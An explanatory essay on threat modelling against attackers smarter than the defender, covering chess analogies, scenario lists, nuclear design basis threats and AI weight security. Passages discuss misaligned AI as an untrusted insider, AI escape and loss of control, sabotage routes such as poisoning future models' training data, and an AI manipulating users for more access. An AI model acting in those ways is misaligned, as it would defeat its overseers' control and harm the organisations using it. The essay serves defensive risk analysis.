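# Specifying threats from an adversary smarter than the defender

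## What a defender must assume about a more capable attacker

Anyone who protects something, such as a bank, a reactor or a computer network, works from a threat model, which describes who or what might attack and with what goals, abilities, knowledge and access. Writing one is fairly routine when attackers think much as the defender does, but hard when an attacker may think of things the defender cannot. AI safety researchers worry about this case in particular because an advanced AI system could be such an attacker or could make another attacker this capable.

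Chess is a small, harmless example of the problem. A novice playing a strong chess program can confidently predict that he will lose, but not which moves will beat him, so he cannot prepare answers to them in advance.

### Predicting the result without the moves

*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment, explains the novice's position using Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the predicted moves. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue must predict some of its moves incorrectly. This is called Vingean unpredictability, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge never wrote a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he once tried something similar, the editor John Campbell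 rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turns the argument into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition. The proof relies on treating "as smart as" and "able to make the same decisions" as equivalent. It rules out only precise and consistent prediction, so a less capable defender may still guess better than chance, just as a chess novice can often predict a stronger player's forced recapture.

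Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* also requires that the domain be too complicated for perfect play and that the weaker party predict without a machine's help. One reader objected in the comments that a person could find Deep Blue's exact move by working through all its calculations on paper. That is correct, though it would take an absurdly long time. A novice with a copy of the program and enough time to run it is no longer limited to a novice's ability to predict its moves.

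The weaker party can still predict the outcome. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict a single turn, but he confidently predicts that they will arrive because he knows where the friend wants to go and trusts the friend's competence. A defender facing a stronger attacker is in a similar position, but wants to prevent the predicted outcome.

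Knowing an attacker's goal also changes how a defender interprets a surprising move. Suppose the novice gives each of Deep Blue's 20 legal moves a probability of 5%. Arbital then introduces RandomBlue, an imaginary player that picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The novice's forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but his forecast of the game is very different. A move he thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, it is probably a good move whose purpose he missed. A defender who only lists the likely attacks and gives each a probability is treating the attacker like RandomBlue, and ignoring that a more capable attacker's surprises probably serve its goal.

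### On the board and off it

The program is still predictable in some respects. The novice needs no skill at chess to know that it will not reach out and upset the board. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds and cannot make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do there. The chess program meets this definition within the game but not in the physical room around it.

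Some domains are so small that greater intelligence stops helping. A perfect player of tic-tac-toe can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. *Rich domain* calls a domain "rich" when its space of options is too large and irregular for people to find all the best strategies, and the known rules do not let them easily set absolute bounds on what someone could achieve. An agent need not be smarter than people overall to be uncontainable in a rich domain. Yudkowsky points out that a program may surprise people by searching a region of options they find awkward to search, even if it performs worse than they do.

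The defender's weak point is the edge of the domain, where an attacker can act in ways the domain's rules don't cover. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer*, a paper on why security protocols fail, repeats the mathematician John Conway's recipe for beating a grandmaster at postal chess: play two grandmasters at once, one as white and one as black, and relay each one's moves to the other. The person in the middle does not need to know how to play chess. A grandmaster could prepare for every line of play and still be unprepared for this, because relaying moves is not a move in chess. A defender's claim that the attacker "cannot leave the board" is therefore a separate assumption from any about how the attacker plays, and studying the attacker's play will not confirm it.

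### Three senses of "smarter"

An attacker can be smarter than a defender by thinking faster. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, asks readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. One day for the captors is then more than 2,700 years for the prisoner, and Vinge has little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out. The captors might have been able to think of every idea the prisoner uses, but only after it was too late. A plan to notice the attack and then respond is worth very little against this kind of attacker.

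An attacker can also be better at searching options open to both sides. Anderson and Needham give the example of a three-message protocol that Denning and Sacco published in 1982 for two parties to agree on a secret key. It was 1994 before Martín Abadi noticed that the recipient could use the last message to pose as the sender. Everything needed to find the flaw had been in print since 1982, so a better searcher would have found it within the first year.

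The attacker may also know facts that the defender lacks. In the extreme case, which Yudkowsky calls strong cognitive uncontainability, the defender would not recognise that the attacker's plan would work even if they saw it in advance.

Vinge made a coarser distinction, between "weak superhumanity", which is only greater speed, and a "strong" kind that he found hard to describe. He doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book, likewise separates speed from quality, and adds a collective form made of many smaller minds. It helps a defender to split quality into search and knowledge, because the remedies differ. More checking helps against an attacker who searches better, but not against one who uses a fact the defender doesn't know, if every check relies on an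 understanding of the world that omits that fact.

Real cases mix the three. On 21 October 2026, Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, reported that an OpenAI model had found a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs a large part of the web. PHP's source code is public, so strictly speaking the defenders had failed at search, but for anyone running a website that week, the flaw was a fact they did not have. Speed also mattered. Two days later, Booth (2026), in *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster*, described researchers racing to patch the flaw while details leaked online and attempts to exploit it surged.

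### Who the adversary is

In the PHP case the AI was a tool, and people decided what to do with the result. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) sorts the dangers of advanced AI by who, if anyone, intends harm. In misuse, a person instructs the system to do damage. In misalignment, the AI is the adversary and knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake there is no adversary, and the paper's example is an AI that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. The paper puts harms that arise from interactions among many people and systems, with no single one at fault, in a separate group. The groups overlap, since a misaligned AI might, for example, recruit a criminal to help steal a copy of it.

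The threat model depends on whether the attacker is a person misusing an AI or a misaligned AI. A person misusing an AI has familiar human motives but can draw on the AI's skill, so it is risky to judge the threat by the person's own ability. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) is a November report by a journalist with no coding experience who used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin, an add-on for website software, that more than 40,000 sites used. It took six hours. A misaligned AI starts with whatever access its owners have given it, so Shah and colleagues treat it as an untrusted insider.

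Accidents are easier to defend against than attacks, because nobody is choosing the worst moment. Anderson and Needham describe a British bank that stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, so that cash machines could check it while the bank's mainframes were busy overnight. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A scratch on the strip would almost never have changed one customer's account number into another's, but a criminal with a card encoder wrote someone else's account number onto his own card and withdrew that person's money with his own PIN.

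*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing machine-learning systems against deliberate attack, quantifies the difference between random inputs and an attacker's. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. That failure rate may be tolerable when inputs arrive only by chance, but an attacker who finds the bad input can use it every time.

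### What a defence claims to stop

Arbital's *AI safety mindset* uses notation from logic to contrast ordinary engineering with security. A bridge-builder's problem has the form "there is a design that stands up", while a defender's has the form "there is a design such that, for all attacks, the attack fails", which is harder to check. Arbital calls the comparison a metaphor, and it slightly understates the bridge-builder's problem, since a bridge must survive every likely storm. But an attacker, unlike a storm, can study the design for weaknesses. If all attacks on a defence have failed so far, that is evidence, but not proof, that the next will fail.

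Arbital's version of the claim covers only attacks "that our opponents can cognitively access", meaning those they can think of. A smarter opponent can think of more, so the same defence may satisfy the claim against one opponent and fail it against another.

A system's attack space is the full set of attacks that someone could try against it, whether or not anyone has thought of them. Coverage is the share of that space that a defence works against. Nobody can count the possible attacks, so people mostly argue about coverage and seldom measure it. A specification's tractability is how far people can design for it, test against it and pay for it. Residual risk is the risk that remains from attacks that the specification leaves out or the defence fails to stop.

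Consider a laboratory with one secret file on a server. Its staff could make four different claims about their defence:

- It stops each attack on a list, such as a stolen password, an infected attachment or a bribed technician.
- It stops each attack open to an attacker of a described capability, say ten skilled people with a year and a million dollars.
- It stops each attack that stays within a resource limit, say a fixed number of computing steps, whatever the method.
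- It stops each attack whatsoever.

A defender can finish testing a list of attacks, but there is no end to the attacks a more capable attacker might try. If the staff test three attacks, the results don't show whether the defense would stop a fourth.

Describing an attacker's capability covers attacks that nobody has named, but someone still has to judge what ten skilled people could do. Rosenthal, Maniatis and colleagues (2004) argue in *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary* that the design of internet defences has to start from such an assessment, but admit that there is no evident consensus on what it should contain. For nuclear sites, governments settle this by issuing an official description, the design basis threat. Similarly, Shah and colleagues plan for AI systems that match or exceed the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and state that their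 approach need not withstand arbitrarily capable AI. They chose this level because they expect capabilities to grow without large sudden jumps, which would give developers the chance to revise the plan. If they are wrong about this, they have also chosen the wrong capability level. Descriptions also go out of date. Until recently, a defender could have inferred quite a lot about what a person could do to a website from the description "no coding experience".

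A defender who assumes a limit on the attacker's resources does not have to judge how clever the attacker is. Carlini and colleagues discuss defences for image-recognition systems in which the attacker may alter each pixel by no more than a small fixed amount. Any alteration within that limit is allowed, and the defence's claim is exact enough that one could in principle compute whether it holds, although the computation is usually too large in practice. They concede that the limit does not match real threats well. An attack that exceeds the limit does not refute the defence, because the claim does not cover it, so it is counted as residual risk. The bribed technician may also belong there, because proofs about computing steps concern a mathematical description of the server that does not include technicians.

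The broadest claim a defender can make, and the hardest to meet, is that a defence stops every attack. Yudkowsky's omnipotence test sets this kind of standard, since it requires an AI design to stay safe even if the AI suddenly knew everything and could do anything. In practice, even this claim often assumes some limit on the attacker's access. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker with no such limit could directly change the internal numbers of an image-recognition system, which would defeat any defence of the kind they study. They also want a threat model for a reason that concerns science more than security. Without a threat model, a claim that a defence works is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute, and no experiment can help anyone choose between two defences.

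## Planning against a list of attack scenarios

The laboratory staff's first claim was that their defence stops each attack on a list. This kind of threat model is a scenario list, which names attacks or other routes to harm and pairs each with a defence.

Listing specific attacks is useful because staff can test for each one and fix the weakness it exploits. They can't do this with a statement as general as "a clever attacker gets in", even though it may be just as true. Suppose they write down that someone might email a technician an infected attachment and then use the technician's laptop to reach the server. They can test this by sending a harmless imitation and counting how many people open it. They can also put one person in charge of the problem, get a price for fixing it and check afterwards that the fix works.

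Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) make this case for advanced AI in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. Most of them work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk. They argue that numbers give an incomplete picture of risk without scenarios, and that scenarios need numbers to help anyone weigh risks against costs and benefits. They also credit this kind of modelling with part of the large safety gains in nuclear power and aviation. Those gains were mostly in protection against accidents, so they are weaker evidence that the modelling works against attackers.

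### From an unacceptable outcome to a threshold

Touzet and colleagues divide the work into scenario building, which traces the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, and risk estimation, which gives each scenario a likelihood and a severity. They use "threat modelling" for cases where someone intends the harm.

The work starts with naming an outcome that the defender will not accept. For the laboratory this is easy, because the outcome is an outsider getting a copy of the secret file. For AI it can be hard. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compared definitions of "loss of control" and found that even the two with the broadest expert backing differ. The *International AI Safety Report*'s definition requires that people have no clear way to regain control, but the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily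 require this. If an AI system escaped and engineers recaptured it a week later, that could count as loss of control under the EU's definition but not under the other. Stix and colleagues instead grade outcomes by severity and by how hard they are to stop. The mildest grade is a "deviation", which does some harm but is fairly easy to contain, and the worst is "strict" loss of control, such as human extinction.

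The defender then looks for routes to the outcome, working either backwards or forwards. A fault tree starts from the bad outcome and shows which combinations of failures would produce it. The smallest combinations usually deserve attention first. The laboratory might lose its file if a password leaks and the server has no second login check, which takes two failures, or if a technician accepts a bribe, which takes only one. An event tree runs forwards from a first event, such as the arrival of an infected attachment, and branches wherever a safeguard could work or fail. System-Theoretic Process Analysis is a method for finding harms that come from the way parts interact, even if no single part breaks. In one of Touzet and colleagues' examples, an automated filter approves a disguised request for a dangerous biology protocol, and the human who could overrule it acts too late.

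Next, the analyst breaks each route into steps, in causal order, and marks the points where a barrier might hold. Each step gets a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have happened. The probability of the whole route is the product of these:

P(route) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

The vertical bar means "given". Touzet and colleagues quote a three-step version by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025). It multiplies the chance that an AI system has a dangerous capability by the chance that someone misuses that capability, given that it exists, and by the chance that harm follows, given the misuse.

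Here is the attachment route over one year, with invented numbers:

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Someone emails the laboratory an infected attachment | 90% |
| A technician opens it | 50% |
| The malware gets past the laptop's antivirus software | 20% |
| The attacker gets from the laptop to the server | 30% |
| The attacker copies the file before anyone notices | 50% |

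The product is 1.35%. Suppose the staff estimate the stolen-password route at 0.3% and the bribed technician at 0.2%. The chance that at least one of the three routes succeeds is then at most their sum, 1.85%. If the director has set a threshold of 1% a year, the staff must add a defence. Training that halves the chance of someone opening the attachment would lower the total to about 1.2%, still above the threshold. Physical security keys for the server, if they cut the fourth step from 30% to 6%, would instead lower the total to 0.77%, which is below it.

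Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators of advanced AI set thresholds in advance, based on how much risk society will tolerate. Developers would model their own risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with the thresholds. The paper leaves the level of the thresholds to policymakers.

### Where the numbers come from

Novel AI risks have little history to calculate a probability from, so modellers mostly ask experts to estimate it. Touzet and colleagues describe a study in which Murray (2025) showed cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult tasks that a language model could solve. The experts then estimated how likely attackers with access to that model were to complete a particular step of an attack.

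*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, builds such estimates into a full procedure. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper that reviews the approach, the modellers turn the experts' answers for each step into a range of plausible values. A computer then runs the scenario many times, drawing a value for each step from its range, and the results give a range for the expected yearly damage. The modellers can also see which step holds attackers back most. Barrett and colleagues applied the procedure to cyberattacks and looked for four effects of AI: more attackers, more attacks by each of them, more damage from a success, and better odds at each step, which is the only one the product formula covers.

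Numbers like these can look more certain than they are, and Touzet and colleagues warn against giving them too much weight. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer broad bands of likelihood, which they combine with six levels of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic.

A more serious error is to treat steps as independent when one cause can affect several. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes an accident over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb began its detonation process. The fall disengaged one of its four safety mechanisms and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, so only the last one worked. An analyst who gave each mechanism an independent 1% chance of failing would have put the chance of those three failing together at one in a million.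 The formula allows for dependence, because each probability depends on what has already happened, but the analyst has to notice the dependence to include it in the numbers.

A more capable attacker makes the error larger. If an attacker in the laboratory's example is twice as likely to succeed at each of the last four steps, the chance of losing the file by this route rises 16-fold, to 21.6%. Touzet and colleagues also point out that a phisher designs the 101st email using what the first 100 failures revealed, so a model that treats every attempt as an independent, identical trial will underestimate the risk. The probabilities in a list of scenarios therefore reflect an assumed level of attacker skill, even if the list doesn't state it.

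### How AI developers use lists

Google DeepMind divides AI dangers into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, which is a very coarse list. Shah and colleagues chose these groups because similar measures could block the routes to harm within each group. They set aside mistakes because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to deal with most of them. They also set aside structural risks because they think these often need new norms or institutions, which are hard for an AI developer to create.

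To plan against misuse, a developer first describes the most plausible ways someone could use an AI model to do severe harm, and the damage to expect from each. The developer then works out which capabilities the model would need, writes test tasks that measure them, and chooses a score at which misuse becomes possible. A model below that score needs no special safeguards, but if a model scores above it, the developer adds safeguards and has a red team (people assigned to attack the defence) look for weaknesses.

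Touzet and colleagues criticise AI developers, including Google DeepMind, for relying too heavily on capability scores. They argue that a score is an input to a risk model and leaves out who the attackers are and which targets they would choose. This is a good objection to treating a score as a measure of risk, but a weaker one to Shah and colleagues' use of the score as a trigger for safeguards, because a developer can act on a trigger before anyone has agreed on the probabilities.

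The findings then go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Clymer and colleagues (2024) proposed an influential six-step framework for AI safety cases. The developer first defines the system and the decision to be made about it, then specifies the unacceptable outcomes, justifies its assumptions about how people will use the system, divides the system into parts, assesses the risk from each part, and assesses the risk from the parts acting together. Shah and colleagues (2025) describe two kinds of safety case about misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the capability to do the harm. In a red-teamed case, the developer argues from the results of attacks on its safeguards.

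Practice has been slower to follow. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before a developer continues any training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its most advanced models. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage of a model's life: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use the model, and protections against misuse and misalignment after release.

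Safety cases and scenario lists overlap, but Touzet and colleagues insist that a safety case cannot replace a scenario list. The writer of a safety case looks for the minimum evidence that would make the claim of safety credible, and need not trace every route to harm. The writer may also replace an untestable claim with a similar testable one. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson made a related complaint in 2011, that a persuasive argument for safety can hide unexamined failures. She thought writers would do better to try to show that their system is unsafe. Touzet and colleagues want developers to build the scenarios first and then use them as evidence in the safety case.

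Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, assesses sabotage risk route by route. Its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) concluded that general evidence about Claude Opus 4 gave strong reassurance against routes that would take long, reliable and undetected work. The evidence gave less reassurance about other routes, so the company also examined the most salient ones separately. The February *Risk Report* (2026) has a heading for each of eight routes by which an AI could sabotage an organisation that uses it, including poisoning the training data of future models and sabotaging decisions within major governments, and a ninth heading for "Other pathways". The August *Risk Report* (2026) has the headings "Specific pathways", "Claim 7: Threat modeling is sufficient" and "Pathway-specific risk assessments", in that order.

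A written list also gives outsiders something definite to review. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined this part of the August report for METR, an organisation that assesses risks from AI. The review was fairly brief and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact passages, but it redacted nothing. Reviewers with so little access can check the reasoning about a listed route, but they are less able to find one that the company missed.

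### Limiting what the AI can reach

A defender can rely less on guessing the AI's route of attack by giving the AI less to work with. For loss of control, Stix and colleagues propose concentrating on what people decide to give the AI: its deployment context (the task and setting), its affordances (resources and opportunities to affect the world), and its permissions (what it may do with those affordances). They set aside the AI's capabilities and behavioral tendencies because researchers do not yet understand well how these contribute to loss of control.

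Suppose the laboratory wants an AI assistant to sort its email. The staff first decide whether the setting is high-stakes, as a power grid or a military system would be, and whether a failure could spread to connected systems. Then they consider which affordances the task requires, which here include access to the mail server but not to the server that holds the secret file. Finally, they follow the principle of least privilege and grant only the permissions the task needs, so the assistant can read and label messages but not send them. If the staff want to give the assistant more freedom, they weigh the benefit against the risk of overseeing it less.

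If the assistant really has no connection to the file server, it cannot take the file from there directly, and the staff do not need to know which methods it would have tried. The limit works the same way whether the AI means harm or malfunctions. Stix and colleagues think this matters because AI systems might still malfunction even if researchers learned how to give them the right goals.

The proposal still requires a list. Stix and colleagues want defenders to consider every action that an affordance could enable, though these are fewer than all the things an attacker might plan. They also recommend threat modelling to find failures that could spread. Their steps include preparing for a future AI that manipulates a poorly informed user into giving it more access, so the laboratory would still have to think about what its assistant might persuade a technician to do.

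Economic pressure may also loosen a limit without any attack on it, because Stix and colleagues expect companies and governments to have growing reasons to use AI in high-stakes settings with broader access. They do not estimate how likely any scenario is, so a developer who adopts their limits has good reason to think the risk has fallen but cannot compare the remaining risk with a threshold.

### What the makers of lists concede

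The laboratory's total of 0.77% covers only the three routes on its list. The true total also includes every route the staff failed to think of, and they can't apply the product formula to those routes because they have no steps to multiply.

Anthropic's Claim 7 concerns this missing part. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's summary on the forum LessWrong, explains that the August report distinguishes the expected harm through the eight listed routes from the expected harm through any other route, and argues that the second is low. The reader found this argument unsatisfying and took it to mean that Anthropic had tried its best to think of routes and had come up with these eight. A list alone probably cannot support a stronger argument. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article in The Next Web, reports that the company has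 since conceded that its February report overlooked a source of risk and that other unknown problems of the kind are now more likely.

Other supporters of lists are fairly open about gaps. Shah and colleagues write that their four areas are not exhaustive. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* presents a method meant to map every possible risk scenario for an AI model, but Touzet and colleagues admit that the published scenarios are not yet comprehensive. Most cover a single subject, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and they usually leave out part of the chain from hazard to harm.

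Ee and colleagues recommend that AI developers compile the methods that attackers use, drawing on real attacks and on research into what is possible. They warn that a public database of these methods could help attackers. They also doubt that any single framework will capture everything, so they would add general protections that do not depend on a particular threat. In the laboratory, requiring two people to approve any access to the file would hinder the bribed technician and might also stop an insider plot that nobody had listed.

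Touzet and colleagues studied five industries, including nuclear power and finance, and found that organisations in them combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events. They want the same for AI, but concede that developers cannot yet give strong guarantees for systems whose inner workings they do not understand. In the meantime, they recommend regularly updating the scenarios with new test results and incident reports. This works if the defender can survive the first attack that was not on the list. The laboratory could add a new route to its list after someone had used it to steal the file, but the thief would already have the secret.

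## Planning against a set level of attacker capability: the design basis threat

Nuclear regulators describe the attackers first and work out the attacks later, because a country cannot wait for someone to steal bomb-grade uranium before planning against the method used. The official description, called the design basis threat (DBT), sets out the attackers that a facility must be able to defeat, and the facility's operator uses it to design and test the protection. The laboratory's staff described attackers in a similar but rougher way when they said their defence would stop ten skilled people with a year and a million dollars.

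Governments agree on nuclear security guidance through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's non-binding guide, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021), explains how to write and use a DBT in enough detail for someone to try the method on a different kind of attacker, such as an AI system.

### Describing the attackers

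The work starts with a national threat assessment. Intelligence agencies, police, customs officers and the nuclear regulator pool what they know about anyone who might steal nuclear material or sabotage a site. They consider at least 20 attributes of each threat, including motive, numbers, weapons, funding, planning ability, computer skills, knowledge of the site and willingness to die. At this stage they describe possible attackers and leave out specific plots. They should include credible capabilities that no attacker has yet demonstrated, because a site that prepares only for known threats may fail against later ones.

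Officials then turn the assessment into a DBT through five tasks. Suppose a country has one research reactor, and its agencies worry about a rich smuggling gang, a militant group that uses truck bombs and a team of foreign hackers.

Officials first screen the groups. They identify the parts of the reactor where an attack could have unacceptable radiological consequences, then ask which groups could carry one out and which of those might want to. The IAEA urges caution about dropping a capable group only because it seems to lack a motive. Officials also record why they dropped each group, so that they can reconsider if they learn something new.

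When officials judge what a group could do, they have to ignore the reactor's existing defences. Suppose they leave the militants out of the DBT because concrete barriers already keep trucks away from the reactor. A few years later, an operator who wanted to save money could check the DBT, find no attacker with a truck bomb, and remove the barriers.

The second task is to collate the attributes by grouping the remaining attackers into types and describing each type. Officials can't simply add up the worst attributes of every group, because the result has to be a combination that one attacker could realistically have. The smugglers have money, the militants are willing to die and the hackers are skilled, but perhaps no group has all three attributes. A DBT that combined them would cost a lot to meet, possibly to stop an attacker that doesn't exist. Officials therefore need to know which attributes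 tend to occur together, which they learn mostly from past attackers.

Next, officials adjust the description for policy reasons. They may raise the assumed capability to allow for gaps in the intelligence or for expected growth in threats. For a new site, building in the extra protection can be cheaper than adding it after the site opens. They may also lower the level if the protection would cost society more than it is worth. A DBT is therefore partly a forecast of who might attack and partly a decision about how much protection to require. Attackers above the chosen level are "beyond design basis", and the state, not the operator, is mainly responsible for stopping them.

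The fourth task is to tailor the description to the site, for example by adding boats if the reactor is on a river. Finally, officials invite comments from other authorities and affected parties, and one authority settles the text. The IAEA suggests reviewing the description about every 12 to 18 months, and sooner if something significant changes.

The operator then uses the DBT to develop attack scenarios, working out which paths the attackers could take to the target, how long each barrier would delay them and how likely each sensor is to detect them. The scenarios should cover every credible combination of attributes, including insiders who help outsiders and hackers who help gunmen. The operator can design defences against these scenarios and test the defences, for instance with mock attacks.

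So the operator ends up with a list of scenarios, but has promised to protect against more than what is on it. The DBT covers anything these attackers could do, so if the militants tunnel into the reactor, the operator has broken that promise even if nobody had written a scenario about tunnels. But the tests cover only the scenarios that somebody wrote.

### The American version

The United States publishes the outline of its DBT in section 73.1 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has had DBTs in its rules since 1979, requires operators to defend with "high assurance" against the attackers described there.

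As of July 2026, the section covers attackers who want to sabotage a site and release radiation, and attackers who want to steal weapons-usable material. It describes both in nearly the same way. The attackers may come as one group through one entrance, or as several groups and individuals through several entrances. They are well trained, including in military skills, and willing to kill or die. An insider may help them passively by giving information, or actively by disabling alarms or joining the fighting. The attackers carry silenced automatic weapons, explosives and incapacitating agents. They may arrive by land or water and coordinate their assault with a truck bomb or a boat bomb.

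The public text doesn't give the number of attackers or the size of the bombs. The IAEA advises governments to protect a working DBT as sensitive information. Attackers who knew how many people a site was prepared for could bring more.

The text limits the attackers' equipment much more clearly than their knowledge and skill. Apart from their vehicles and bombs, they have only what they can carry by hand. But they have "sufficient knowledge" to find the equipment or locations that matter for a successful attack, so an operator can't count on their ignorance. The entry for hackers is just "A cyber attack" and doesn't describe their skill, tools or access. The IAEA's model DBT calls for more detail, including whether the attackers can write their own software tools or tamper with the site's suppliers, and how long they can keep trying.

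### Stopping an attack in time

Once an operator has a scenario, security engineers commonly measure the protection system by its chance of stopping the attack:

P(effective) = P(interruption) × P(neutralisation)

Interruption means that guards reach the attackers before they finish. Neutralisation means that the guards then defeat them, and its probability assumes that the guards arrived in time. An alarm helps only if it meets a timing condition:

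time the attackers still need > time the guards need to respond

The response time includes the time it takes someone to check that the alarm is real.

Suppose thieves want material from a vault, and the guards need 270 seconds to respond. With invented numbers, the thieves' path might look like this:

| Step | Chance of detection as the step starts | Length of step | Time the thieves still need |
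|---|---|---|---|
| Climb the fence | 50% | 20 seconds | 380 seconds |
| Break through the door | 80% | 120 seconds | 360 seconds |
| Open the vault | 90% | 180 seconds | 240 seconds |
| Take the material | 0% | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |

The guards arrive in time if they get an alarm from the fence or the door. If the sensors fail independently, both miss the thieves 10% of the time (50% × 20%), so the probability of interruption is 90%. If the guards then win 80% of the time, the system stops 72% of such attacks. The vault has the best sensor, but it doesn't help because the guards would arrive 30 seconds too late after an alarm there. If the operator moved the guards closer and cut their response time to 230 seconds, they would also arrive in time after a vault alarm. The probability of interruption would rise to 99%, and the system would stop about 79% of attacks.

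The result depends heavily on the attackers' attributes. Their tools affect how long each step takes, their tactics affect the chance of detection, and their numbers and weapons affect the fight. With the original guards, if the thieves bring better tools that halve the time they need for the door and the vault, they need only 230 seconds after reaching the fence, so even the earliest alarm comes too late. The system's effectiveness falls from 72% to zero, although every sensor and guard performs as well as before.

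A hacker could have the same effect by turning off the fence and door alarms together, in which case the sensors would no longer fail independently. The IAEA considers it very unlikely that a cyberattack alone could remove nuclear material, but it wants scenarios to include cyberattacks because they could disable the measures that detect and delay thieves.

### Weak intruders at Y-12

Early on the morning of 28 July 2012, three people cut through three fences at Y-12, a complex in Tennessee that processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons. They reached the building that holds highly enriched uranium, defaced it and beat on its outer wall with a hammer. They were an 82-year-old nun and two other antiwar activists (Liang, 2012, *Security Snafu*). Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year.

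The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) recounts that the alarms went off. One officer inside the building checked the area with a movable camera, which site policy did not allow for this purpose. The camera showed the intruders, but the officer didn't notice them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Officers who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance work. The first officer to drive to the scene noticed the intruders only when they walked up to the car to surrender.

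A fixed camera covering the area had been out of service for about six months. Managers received a daily report of broken equipment but never worked out the combined effect of the failures. A senior security official thought that false alarms and too much reliance on stopgaps, such as sending an officer to look when a camera was broken, might have made the guards complacent.

Y-12 belongs to the Energy Department, so the NRC's rule does not apply there, but these intruders were far weaker than the attackers in that rule. A review two months earlier had found that Y-12's systems gave a high probability of detecting intruders. The Inspector General did not dispute this but noted that the review covered only the alarm system. In the formula above, an alarm counts as detection only if someone takes it seriously.

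A defence strong enough for a DBT may also stop anyone weaker if it works as designed. At Y-12, however, a camera was broken and the guards were inattentive when intruders got in. Describing a stronger attacker in the DBT would not have fixed these problems. The break-in is therefore poor evidence that officials had set the DBT too low, and better evidence that a highly rated site can still fail against weak intruders. A more capable attacker could have used the same gaps to do much more harm.

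### Security levels for AI developers

AI developers need to protect their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. Someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), an American research organisation, sorted attackers into five categories of capability and defined a security level (SL) to match each:

| Level | Attacks it is meant to stop | Independent layers of security |
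|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Not specified |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Not specified |
| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates or insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers and similar institutions | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of these institutions | 8 |

To build the levels, RAND interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 methods of stealing weights, from cracking passwords to an armed break-in. The experts helped score each method's feasibility for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND then assigned the defence against each method to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method. Eight of the methods are probably out of reach for the three weaker categories but not for the strongest, so a developer who planned only for criminals could overlook them.

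These levels therefore rest partly on a list, but RAND assumed that the list was incomplete, especially for states. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Anyone who judged state hackers by the public record would underestimate them. RAND's answer is to add layers of defense, since a secret method that defeats one layer may not defeat the next. This works only if the layers are independent, and the four safety mechanisms on the bomb that fell on Goldsboro were not.

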